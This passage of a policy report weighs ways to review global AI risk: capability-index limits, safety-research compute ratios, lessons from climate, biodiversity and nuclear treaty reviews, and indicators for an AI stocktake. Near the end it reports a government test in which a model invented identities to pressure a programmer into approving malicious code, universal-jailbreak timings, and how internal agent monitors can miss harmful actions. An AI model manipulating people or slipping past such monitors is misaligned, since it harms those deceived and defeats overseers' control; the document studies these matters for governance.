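The last of these addresses the danger of AI systems improving their successors without human oversight, which he and Pachocki both emphasise. Anthropic has begun to publish related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), the data scientist Ben Lorica likewise argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve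 at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

Kaplan does not say what level of any of these measurements should make a company stop. His proposal would give a fuller picture of the danger than loss alone, but a limit based on four measurements needs a rule for combining them. Companies could stop when any one measurement passed its threshold, which would be cautious and simple, or they could weigh all four together, which would leave room for argument each time.

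Kaplan's choice of scale does not appear to favour his employer, Anthropic, because on the published scores an index limit would probably restrict Anthropic first. On Anthropic's version of the index, its unreleased November model scores 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 176.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. However, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's only in their public one, and it had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

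### Who would check the scores

Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models are unreleased, so outsiders cannot test them. Both companies have committed to accept embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to that of its staff.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of what the public would learn from limits on measured capability. Evaluators with extensive access judged how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They were free to publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

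Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of a limit. But governments taking part in a stocktake would have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the basis for them, whereas climate negotiators can consult several independent temperature records, each with published data.

### Governments and red lines

In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the federal government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

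A limit on growth would restrict how fast measured capability rises, unlike the ceilings Pachocki has in mind. If the government allowed 5 index points a year, a developer at 180 could reach 185 after one year and 205 after five. The government could set this limit without knowing at what score the danger begins, which is the hardest thing to establish about any ceiling. But a growth limit never requires anyone to stop. It would also depend even more heavily on the index's accuracy, because officials would have to measure a 5-point difference when the uncertainty range for a single model is about 6 points wide.

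Others have proposed bans that don't depend on a scale. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which AI behaviours and uses to ban. Suggested examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human permission. Inspectors could check the first ban by examining who or what has authority to launch, without measuring capability. They would still need a capability test for the second, but it would only have to give a yes or no answer.

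With less than a month left, governments had not reached such an agreement. The principle that Trump and Xi accepted in Shenzhen covers only major military decisions, and Britain's Manchester Compact was still a proposal.

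## A fixed share of spending or compute for safety research

Companies can count their spending more easily than they can measure what a model can do, and they can promise to spend more on safety before anyone has agreed where the danger begins. A ratio target needs four parts:

- a numerator, the spending or compute that counts as safety research;
- a denominator, the larger total that assessors divide it by;
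- a reporting rule, which settles who publishes the figures, how often, and who checks them;
- a deadline.

A ratio also specifies how much each party must contribute, which the temperature goal did not. If every developer must spend a third of its own research budget on safety, nobody has to negotiate over who makes up a collective shortfall.

### One third and one fifth

In October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. It asked governments to fund academic and non-profit safety work in at least the same proportion. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues repeated the fraction for large technology companies and public funders in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science* in May 2024. They also counted "ethical use" toward the third, which could cover work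 on bias or privacy. Neither text has a deadline, a reporting rule or a calculation showing why the share should be a third.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. According to Gan (2026) in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the company pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years. Because the pledge covered only compute already secured, it would not grow as the company acquired more. Suppose a company has contracts for 100 units of compute and promises 20 of them over four years, or 5 a year. If it then signs more contracts and uses 250 units in the fourth year, those 5 units are 2 per cent of that year's total.

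The team never got the compute it was promised, according to people familiar with its work cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and disbanded it in May 2024 after both heads of the team resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing resources (quoted in TheBlaze). A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

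That last figure seems to be a share of all OpenAI's compute. The pledge covered only its 2023 stock and had three years left to run, so the figure alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke it. The refused requests are stronger evidence. But OpenAI hadn't promised a yearly schedule or public accounting, so outsiders had to rely on resignations and unnamed sources to learn how the pledge was going.

### What companies publish now

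Anthropic has published the clearest figure so far, estimating that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). The company tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators check the figures.

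To raise safety research from 6 per cent of its R&D compute to a third without using more compute in total, a company would have to multiply its safety compute by 5.6 and cut the rest of its R&D compute by 29 per cent. If it left the rest unchanged, it would need nearly eight times as much safety compute.

A single week is a small sample, and one large training run could lower the share substantially. A compute ratio may also understate the safety effort if safety researchers need fewer chips than colleagues who train new models. A spending ratio would include salaries, but outsiders can't calculate one. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but doesn't list safety separately.

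No other leading developer appears to have published a comparable share. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). But monitoring is a running cost of using AI, and it can grow while safety research shrinks. A 20 per cent overhead is also about 17 per cent of the total (20 out of 120). Governments usually announce amounts instead of shares, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025.

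The choice of numerator and denominator can nearly triple the result. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an invented example of the accounts they want companies to publish. Capability research takes 64 per cent of all compute, research that does little for capability takes 4 per cent, and safeguard classifiers, which watch for misuse by customers, take another 4 per cent. Most of the rest serves customers. All four of these ratios describe the same company:

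| What counts as safety | Divided by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research | All compute | 4% |
| Non-capability research | All research compute | 6% |
| Non-capability research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Non-capability research and classifiers | Research compute and classifiers | 11% |

The proposal also includes a reporting rule, which OpenAI's pledge lacked. A company would log every job run on its chips, convert usage on different chips into a common unit, classify each job and publish the totals. In the full version, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest doing this every two weeks, with an outside auditor and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capability category. They want the figures published in documents where false statements carry legal liability, such as financial disclosures.

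They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent even when a company has strong reasons to cheat. That might be tolerable for policing a large cut in capability research. But if the error is 6 per cent of all compute, it is larger than the 4 per cent that goes to non-capability research in their example.

### Raising the ratio without new research

A company that has promised to spend a third of its $1 billion R&D budget on safety can keep the promise merely by relabeling other research as safety research.

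| Activity | Cost | Safety at first? | Safety after relabelling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling advanced AI | $60m | Yes | Yes |
| Filters that block harmful requests | $90m | No | Yes |
| Training models to follow instructions reliably | $110m | No | Yes |
| Protecting model weights from theft | $80m | No | Yes |
| Everything else | $660m | No | No |
| **Safety share** | | **6%** | **34%** |

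The company has not hired a researcher or run an extra experiment. It has not lied either, since a reasonable person could call each of the three relabelled activities safety work. According to Tech Brew, Sam Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A ratio target would give every company a reason to look for safety-adjacent projects to count towards it.

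A strict definition of capability research helps. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) prefer to count some harmless work as capability research rather than leave out work that should count, because companies could then continue that work under another name. They admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to be exact. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capability, even if it also improves safety.

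That rule would close most of the loophole in the example, but it would also give the company a reason to favour safety research with no commercial use. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. The method made models less likely to give harmful answers, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, so it would count against the company under the strict rule.

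### NATO and the aid target

Governments have decades of experience with two goals that set spending as a share of the economy. NATO members agreed in 2014 that those spending less than 2 per cent of GDP on defence would aim to reach that level within a decade. Rich countries accepted a United Nations target in 1970 to give 0.7 per cent of national income in development aid by the mid-1970s.

Compliance with the two targets has differed widely. Three NATO members met the 2 per cent guideline in 2014, and by 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to meet it. Aid from the main donor countries averaged 0.33 per cent of national income in 2024, less than half the 0.7 per cent target after more than fifty years, and only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden reached the target. Britain had reached it in 2013 and wrote it into law in 2015, but its government cut aid to 0.5 per cent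 from 2021 and later announced a further cut to 0.3 per cent.

Neither target was legally binding between countries. But NATO members worried about Russia's invasions of Ukraine and about an American president who questioned whether he would defend allies that spent too little. Donors who missed the aid target faced little more than criticism. This suggests that fear and pressure from a powerful partner raised defence spending more than the percentage did, though the percentage gave that partner a specific figure to demand. A safety-research ratio would probably work like the aid target until governments feared an AI disaster as much as European governments fear Russia.

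Countries relabelled spending under both goals. In 2015 Britain reported defence spending of 2 per cent after it began counting war pensions and other items, as NATO's rules allowed. In 2025 NATO adopted a goal of 5 per cent by 2035, with up to 1.5 points of that for related purposes such as infrastructure, and Italian politicians soon suggested counting a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily. Donors may count the cost of housing refugees at home for their first year as aid. In 2022 Britain spent more than a quarter of its aid budget on this.

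A shrinking denominator can also make a share misleading. Greece's military spending stayed above 2 per cent of GDP after 2009 despite heavy cuts, because its economy was shrinking too.

It is harder to tell what the two targets achieved. NATO has a list of the forces it wants from each member, and in 2025 Spain's prime minister argued that his country could supply its part for 2.1 per cent of GDP, while NATO's secretary general put the cost at 3.5 per cent. They disagreed about the cost of forces they had already agreed on, but AI safety has no such list. The aid target was originally based on a calculation of how much capital poor countries needed in order to grow. When the economists Michael Clemens and Todd Moss repeated the calculation with data from the early 2000s, they got 0.01 per cent of rich countries' GDP for the poorest countries, but governments kept the old target.

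### How much should a society spend?

The economist Charles Jones has tried to derive a share for AI instead of picking one. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a person who divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after about a decade. The person cares only about their own life, so future generations count for nothing. At the best choice,

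*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, *δ* is the risk, and *v* is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million and the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so *v* is around 180. With a risk of 1 per cent and a cautious 0.01 for *η*, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the best share is about 1.8 per cent of income.

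In the full model, spending *x* lowers the risk along a curve:

*risk* = *δ*₀(1 − *φ*) + *δ*₀*φe*^(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and *α* is how effective the spending is. In the baseline, *δ*₀ is 1 per cent, half of that is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

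Jones isn't sure of any of these values, so he ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. For the United States, with a GDP of around $30 trillion, that is about $2.4 trillion, far more than a third of all AI companies' research budgets combined.

In 33.1 per cent of the simulations, however, the best amount was zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of expected life, which is approximately when

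*ξ* × *T* × *W* > 1

where *ξ* is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years until the danger arrives, and *W* is the expected loss of life from the removable risk, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the result would be 0.3, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

Existing estimates of the risk span that range. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03 per cent, and the median expert put it at 1.1 per cent. With Jones's other baseline values, the first estimate implies spending nothing and the second implies slightly more than the baseline 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. The average of 8.1 per cent is therefore a poor treaty target, but the model gives good reason to think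 that spending very little is a gamble that the lower estimates are right. A company has less reason to spend than Jones's typical person because it ignores most of the deaths a catastrophe would cause, which is an argument for a shared minimum.

### Effort and results

The least certain quantity in Jones's model is how much risk a dollar of research removes. Nobody has measured it, so Jones tried values of *ξ* from 0 to 0.99. A safety ratio doesn't measure it either. If a company raises its safety share from 6 to 33 per cent, a stocktake can show that the company is making more effort. But its researchers may have found nothing useful, or its next model may have become dangerous faster than they could learn to control it.

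In one scenario in Gan's model, developing AI at full speed with 5 per cent of compute going to safety has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving compute from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51 per cent. Gan presents these figures as the results of assumed risks, and the improvement would be smaller if safety research were less productive. Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a constant share of compute for safety before knowing how productive the research will be, unless safety work also makes AI more capable.

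The ratio can also rise because total research compute falls. Larsen and Dean's plan would cut capability research from 64 to 19 per cent of compute and raise non-capability research from 4 to 11 per cent. Non-capability research would then climb from 6 to 37 per cent of research compute, above the one-third goal. If it had stayed at 4 per cent of all compute, the ratio would still have reached 17 per cent. That rise might reflect a real fall in danger, since capability would grow more slowly, but a company could also reach 17 per cent by more than tripling its safety research without slowing its capability research.

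Adding up companies' efforts can also mislead, because the outcome may depend on a single company. If one developer learns how to detect deception in a model and publishes the method, the others can use it. Hirshleifer called this a best-shot good, in which the result depends on the single most successful effort. Ten companies could each spend a third of their budgets on the same failed idea. For weakest-link dangers, where the outcome depends on the least careful company, the average share could be high even if one company did no safety research and ignored what the others discovered.

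## International goals reviewed without a single physical measure

Governments already regularly review several international goals that no single number measures. An AI agreement without a numeric target would have to work similarly, so the record of these reviews gives some indication of what it could achieve. The closest example is part of the Paris Agreement itself.

### The Paris Agreement's goal on adaptation

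In Article 7 of the Paris Agreement, the parties set a global goal on adaptation alongside the temperature limit. It commits them to "enhancing adaptive capacity, strengthening resilience and reducing vulnerability to climate change". Adaptation has no common unit like the tonne used for emissions. The Netherlands may need higher dikes and Kenya may need crops that survive drought, and there is no standard way to compare progress on the two. Success is also hard to observe, since it consists of deaths and losses that did not happen.

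For eight years the goal had little more detail than that. At the 2023 climate conference the parties added 11 targets, which *Unpacking the Belém decision on the Global Goal on Adaptation (GGA)* describes as thematic and dimensional. The thematic targets cover subjects such as water, food and health, while the dimensional ones cover stages of policy, from assessing risks to monitoring results. By 2030, for instance, every country should have a national adaptation plan or something similar.

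Experts then spent two years cutting several thousand possible indicators to a list of 100. At the COP30 conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, negotiators shortened and rewrote the list, and the parties adopted 59 Belém Adaptation Indicators. *GGA*, a commentary from CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, calls the result cautious and politically negotiated.

Much of the dispute was about money. Some of the proposed indicators counted a country's own spending on adaptation. African and Arab governments asked for a two-year delay because they thought such indicators would shift the cost onto developing countries, when the Paris Agreement expects rich countries to help pay. Pulse Kenya's *COP30* (2025) reports a wider fear that hasty adoption would lock in an unfair system. Panama, Sierra Leone, Canada and the European Union all voiced frustration with the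 final list, according to Eco-Business' *Global climate talks end with adaptation disagreements and no fossil fuel pledge*.

Countries use the indicators voluntarily, and the parties agreed that nobody should use them to compare countries. CGIAR points out that the decision also acknowledges gaps in data, baselines and methods. Without a baseline, an assessor can't tell whether a country has improved, let alone whether it has improved enough. IIED's *From aspiration to application* (2026) advises governments to test a small subset of the indicators first to find out which ones they can measure.

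In *Next Steps for the Belém Adaptation Indicators* (2026), C2ES expects the indicators to inform the second global stocktake, which ends in 2028. But the parties are not due to review the indicators until 2029, so they will find any faults too late for that stocktake unless they bring the review forward.

The draft UNFCCC decision that negotiators discussed at COP31 in November 2026 shows how much less a reviewer can say about adaptation than about emissions. It cites the fall in expected warming from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C as progress on emissions. For adaptation, it only acknowledges progress in planning and calls for further efforts to turn plans into action, so a reader can't tell even roughly how much of the necessary work the world has done.

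Finance is the only part of adaptation for which a shortfall can be calculated. UNEP estimated in 2025 that developing countries would need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035, and that they had received about $26 billion in international public finance in 2023. The gap is large and fairly clear, but it measures spending on protection rather than how well protected countries are.

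### Twenty-three targets for nature

The 196 parties to the UN biodiversity convention adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework in December 2022. Its mission for 2030 is to halt and reverse the loss of nature. No single unit can measure coral, beetles and peat bogs, so the parties set 23 separate targets. These range from numeric ones, such as conserving 30 per cent of land and sea, to ones without a number, such as giving city dwellers more green space.

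Governments set their own national targets and report progress towards those rather than the global ones. They also supply data on a shared set of headline indicators. The convention's secretariat combines the reports into a global assessment that doesn't rank countries. The parties then negotiate a response, which they first did in October 2026 at the COP17 conference in Yerevan, Armenia.

CBD's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026), which comes from a revised draft of the assessment, draws on national reports from 129 countries. The share of parties that supplied data ranged from 7 to 78 per cent depending on the headline indicator, and no country supplied data on every indicator. The secretariat considered the data too patchy for firm conclusions about collective progress.

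It could still warn that the world would miss the 2030 targets unless countries moved much faster, partly because governments themselves rated fewer than half of their national targets as on track. Those national targets were often weaker than the global ones. Dwyer (2026), in *COP17*, reports that countries were falling short on 22 of the 23 global targets.

A numeric target allows a more exact assessment. The framework aims for $200 billion a year in biodiversity funding by 2030. Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature* puts total funding for 2020 to 2023 at $186 billion, or about $47 billion a year if it covers all four years. But nobody can add a shortfall in dollars to a shortage of protected areas or a rise in pollution to get a total gap for nature.

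### A scorecard that grades on a curve

The secretariat did try to sum up each target in an overall score from 0 to 1. These are four of the 23 in the July draft:

| Target | Parties whose national targets cover at least half of it | National targets on track | Indicator score | Parties supplying data | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8: climate change and nature | 62% | 43% | 50% | 18% | 0.75 |
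| 5: use and trade of wild species | 60% | 42% | 83% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 4: extinctions | 70% | 36% | 0% | 68% | 0.25 |
| 19: finance | 41% | 33% | 25% | 68% | 0.13 |

One rule reproduces all 23 scores:

*score* = ½ × (*coverage grade* × *progress grade*) + ½ × *indicator score*

The coverage grade comes from the first column of percentages and the progress grade from the second. Each grade is 1 if the target is in the top third of the range across all targets, 0.5 if in the middle third and 0 if in the bottom third. Target 8 was in the top third for both, so its score was ½ × (1 × 1) + ½ × 0.50 = 0.75, the highest of any target.

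Yet governments considered only 43 per cent of their national targets on this subject to be on track. Target 8 got full marks for progress because no target did better than 50 per cent. If the actual percentages replace the grades, its score drops to

½ × (0.62 × 0.43) + ½ × 0.50 = 0.38

and Target 5 overtakes it with 0.54. By October, Target 8 was the only one that the world was on course to meet, as Varshney (2026) reports in *CBD COP17*. In the July draft, fewer than one party in five had supplied any figures for it.

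The three targets with the most data, on protected areas, extinctions and finance, had indicator scores of 25 per cent or less. Targets 16 and 20, on consumption and capacity-building, each scored 75 per cent with data from fewer than a fifth of parties. This pattern may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to distrust good scores based on few reports. Relative grades also can't show whether the best result is good enough. An AI stocktake that scored cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks against one another would have the same problem.

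### What Yerevan produced

When the parties negotiated their response in August, the draft still contained many square brackets, which mark wording that some governments have not accepted. One bracketed phrase asked countries for "increased ambition". Another passage said the findings should be "facilitative, non-intrusive and nonpunitive", according to CBD's *Planning, monitoring, reporting and review* (2026). In the final text, governments still urged one another to be more ambitious in closing the gaps, and noted "with deep concern" that they would miss the 2030 goals without faster action, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

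They also adopted the Yerevan Pathway, a list of priorities up to 2030 that includes cutting subsidies that harm nature. Donors announced nearly $2 billion in new funding, according to CBD's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). It is not yet known whether countries will strengthen their national targets in response. Varshney judged that the conference had done little more than postpone decisions.

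As at Belém, the hardest argument was over who should pay. Developed countries had missed a target to provide at least $20 billion a year by 2025, and some major economies wanted more countries to join the list of donors. The parties agreed to let volunteers "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference, in 2028.

IDDRI's *Operationalizing the biodiversity Global Review to strengthen CBD effectiveness* (2026) argued before the review that it should become a permanent way of holding the parties collectively responsible. The framework has improved somewhat on the previous set of biodiversity targets in this respect. By 2020 only about half of the parties had adopted national targets matching the global ones, and by July 2026 the figure was 82 per cent.

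### Nuclear safety and questions from peers

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl accident, aims for "a high level of nuclear safety worldwide". It deliberately commits countries to general principles instead of detailed standards. The treaty includes no numeric measure of safety, although engineers could have supplied one, such as the core damage frequency that regulators use.

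Every three years, each country submits a report on matters such as its regulator's independence, the design of its reactors and its emergency plans. Other governments read the report and send written questions. They meet for about two weeks, divide into groups and question each country in person. The groups record good practices and challenges, and the country has to address the challenges in its next report. The discussions are confidential, and the countries publish only a summary.

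The meetings don't determine whether the world as a whole is safe enough. The lack of an overall verdict matters less than it would for emissions, because one badly run reactor can cause a disaster however high the average standard is.

This scrutiny has limits. Japan had been through four rounds of it before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and the plant was still not protected against the tsunami that caused it. The parties held a special meeting in 2012. Switzerland later proposed an amendment that would have required designers of new plants to prevent releases that contaminate the surrounding land for years, and operators of existing plants to apply the same objective when looking for improvements.

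The United States and Russia were among the amendment's opponents. Upgrading old reactors could be very expensive, and the amendment would have taken years to ratify. In February 2015 the parties dropped it and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety by consensus. The declaration contains a similar objective for new plants and calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements to old ones, but it isn't legally binding. Governments began to report on it at the 2017 review meeting. These meetings normally take place every three years, but the pandemic forced governments to combine the 2020 meeting with the next one, in March 2023.

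Here, an accident led to a stronger commitment, though a weaker one than Switzerland wanted. The European Union had already gone further in 2014 by writing a comparable safety objective into binding law for its members.

### A duty to disarm with no timetable

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits every party to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The parties normally meet every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. No independent body assesses progress on disarmament, and the five nuclear-armed members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) largely decide for themselves what to report.

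Nuclear disarmament, unlike biodiversity, has an obvious unit, the warhead. By outside estimates, the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025, and the goal is zero. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no deadline for reaching it. A reviewer can therefore report how many warheads remain but not how many should remain by now, and a government can keep its arsenal for decades while maintaining that it is negotiating in good faith.

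Of the ten review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1975 to 2022, four ended with an agreed final document. Two of those documents contained specific promises. In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps, including bringing the nuclear test ban treaty into force, which still hasn't happened. In 2010 they adopted a plan with 64 actions. The 2015 conference failed because the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a proposal for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final text, over passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had seized.

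The big reductions in nuclear weapons came mainly from decisions in Washington and Moscow, including treaties with numerical limits. The last of these, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Precise limits and years of inspections did not protect the treaty when relations between the two countries broke down.

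### How much a number would have helped

| Regime | Could reviewers say whether the parties together were on track? | Did a finding lead to stronger commitments? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation goal | No, except for finance | More detailed targets and indicators, all voluntary | Who pays, and missing baselines |
| Biodiversity framework | Yes, but not how far off track overall | A list of priorities; new national targets optional | Who pays, and patchy data |
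| Convention on Nuclear Safety | No, they assess countries separately | A non-binding declaration after Fukushima | Cost of upgrading old plants |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | They could count warheads but had no schedule | Promises in 2000 and 2010, many unfulfilled | Military rivalry and regional conflicts |

The lack of a number hurt the adaptation goal most, because governments could not agree even on what would count as improvement. The other cases give less support to the idea that a number would have made the review succeed. A warhead target for 2022 would not have persuaded Russia to accept criticism over Zaporizhzhia, and American opposition to the Swiss amendment was not about how to measure safety.

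The biodiversity framework's finance target included a sum and a deadline, and rich countries still missed it. The number made the failure hard to deny, which gave developing countries a specific grievance at Yerevan. The emissions pledges that followed the first climate stocktake also fell short. In both cases, governments knew this and disagreed about who should do more.

This comparison can misstate the value of a number, because governments don't choose at random which goals get one. They may leave a goal vague because they already disagree about it, or because the most powerful among them don't want to be held to it. The nuclear-armed states, for example, have resisted a timetable for disarmament for decades. A vague goal can therefore result from the same conflict that later blocks the review, and adding a number would not resolve that conflict.

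### What carries over to AI

Several features of these reviews would need no common measure of AI risk. Governments could report on how they supervise frontier developers, answer written questions from one another, and explain at the next meeting what they had done about each weakness. Such reviews would suit dangers that depend on the least careful actor better than a collective total would. But they would share the weakness of the nuclear reviews, because reviewers would depend on what each government chose to disclose, and a government might know little about the models that companies keep for internal use.

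An AI agreement could combine several kinds of target, as the biodiversity framework does. It could have separate goals for the security of model weights, incident reporting and independent testing, with a number wherever one makes sense. Its assessors should publish each result with the share of countries that supplied data, as the biodiversity convention's secretariat did. They should also say in advance what level counts as success, so that nobody has to adjust the standard to fit the results.

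Other features depend on technical agreement that took decades to build. Governments that question one another about reactors can refer to the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and their experts broadly agree on what can go wrong in a plant. The agency's inspectors also check that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to make them. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and they aim to detect the loss of that much fresh, separated plutonium within a month.

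AI inspectors have no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use as a threshold. They can measure a model's training compute, but they don't know how much is enough for a catastrophe. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which studied the IAEA and several other bodies for lessons about AI, argues that both national rules and international oversight build on standards that experts have already agreed on. Microsoft has a commercial interest in industry helping to write those standards, but the nuclear record supports its claim that standards come first. Without them, a reviewer could ask whether a developer had tested its model but would have no agreed basis for calling the tests inadequate.

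Technical standards aren't enough on their own either. Finke argues that governments accepted nuclear inspections, an unprecedented degree of international control at the time, because they strongly believed that nuclear war threatened their own people. In his proposals for an AI treaty, he assumes that signatories would take the danger from AI about as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. If they didn't, they would probably want a review more like the one for adaptation, in which countries report voluntarily and nobody compares them.

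## What a global AI stocktake could assess from indicators

Without a numeric goal, an AI stocktake would have to rely on indicators, which are quantities that assessors track to inform a judgement. Assessors would choose questions, pick indicators for each, collect the data, judge the trend and state their findings.

A stocktake could assess whether people still direct the research that produces new AI models. One indicator is the share of research tasks that AI leads. Developers would supply the figures under a common definition, and an independent examiner would check a sample. Assessors would then compare the results with the previous stocktake. They might find that the share had risen at four of six developers and that the other two had sent no data.

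The choice of questions is partly political. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) warns that an assessment confined to the dangers of advanced AI could frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. A broader assessment would take longer and give governments more to argue about.

### Five groups of indicators

Capability indicators measure what models can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models scored about 20 per cent in 2024 and were near-perfect 15 months later. Assessors would have to replace tests that models had mastered, and run the old and new tests side by side for a while to avoid mistaking the effect of a new test for a change in capability.

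One measure of safeguards is how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any harmful request in a given field. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that this took 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Jailbreak times are also uninformative for models whose weights are public, since users can remove the safeguards.

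Incident counts need a denominator, such as the amount of AI use. Stanford University's AI Index counted 362 AI incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell by 22 per cent. A count of harms also leaves out near misses. For example, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on a British government test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The AI Security Institute found no evidence of harm, but assessors would want to know about such a case.

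Oversight inside companies covers how much work AI does there and who checks it. Until recently outsiders had almost no figures on this.

Government capacity is the ability of public bodies to examine what companies report. A simple measure is the number of governments with an institute that can test frontier models. An international network of such institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, but the institutes' staffing and access to models vary widely. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that countries with AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

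### Anthropic's measures of research and oversight

Anthropic published its figures on AI-performed research and agent oversight in September 2026. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, gives the results for August. AI led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work, at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and performed none with full autonomy.

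An AI model rates how automated the work is. Park notes that outsiders would need a common method and a check on the model's ratings, perhaps by another company's model. The share of tasks led by AI also doesn't show which tasks matter. If AI led 26 per cent of the work and all of that was routine, people would still control the direction of research, but they might not if it included choosing what to train next.

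The company tracks the share of agent actions that an automated monitor covers, how quickly reviews happen, and how often the monitor steps in or refers a case to a person. About 30,000 agents were active at once on its busiest internal platform. The monitor covered 100 per cent of actions and blocked 0.002 per cent, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

Coverage and the block rate don't show how many harmful actions the monitor misses. The monitor blocks 20 of every million actions. If all 20 are harmful and it catches 90 per cent of harmful actions, there are about 22 in total and it misses about two. If it catches only 10 per cent, there are 200 and it misses 180. Coverage and the block rate would be the same in both cases. Assessors would therefore need the detection rate, which testers can estimate by planting known misbehaviour and measuring what share of it the monitor catches.

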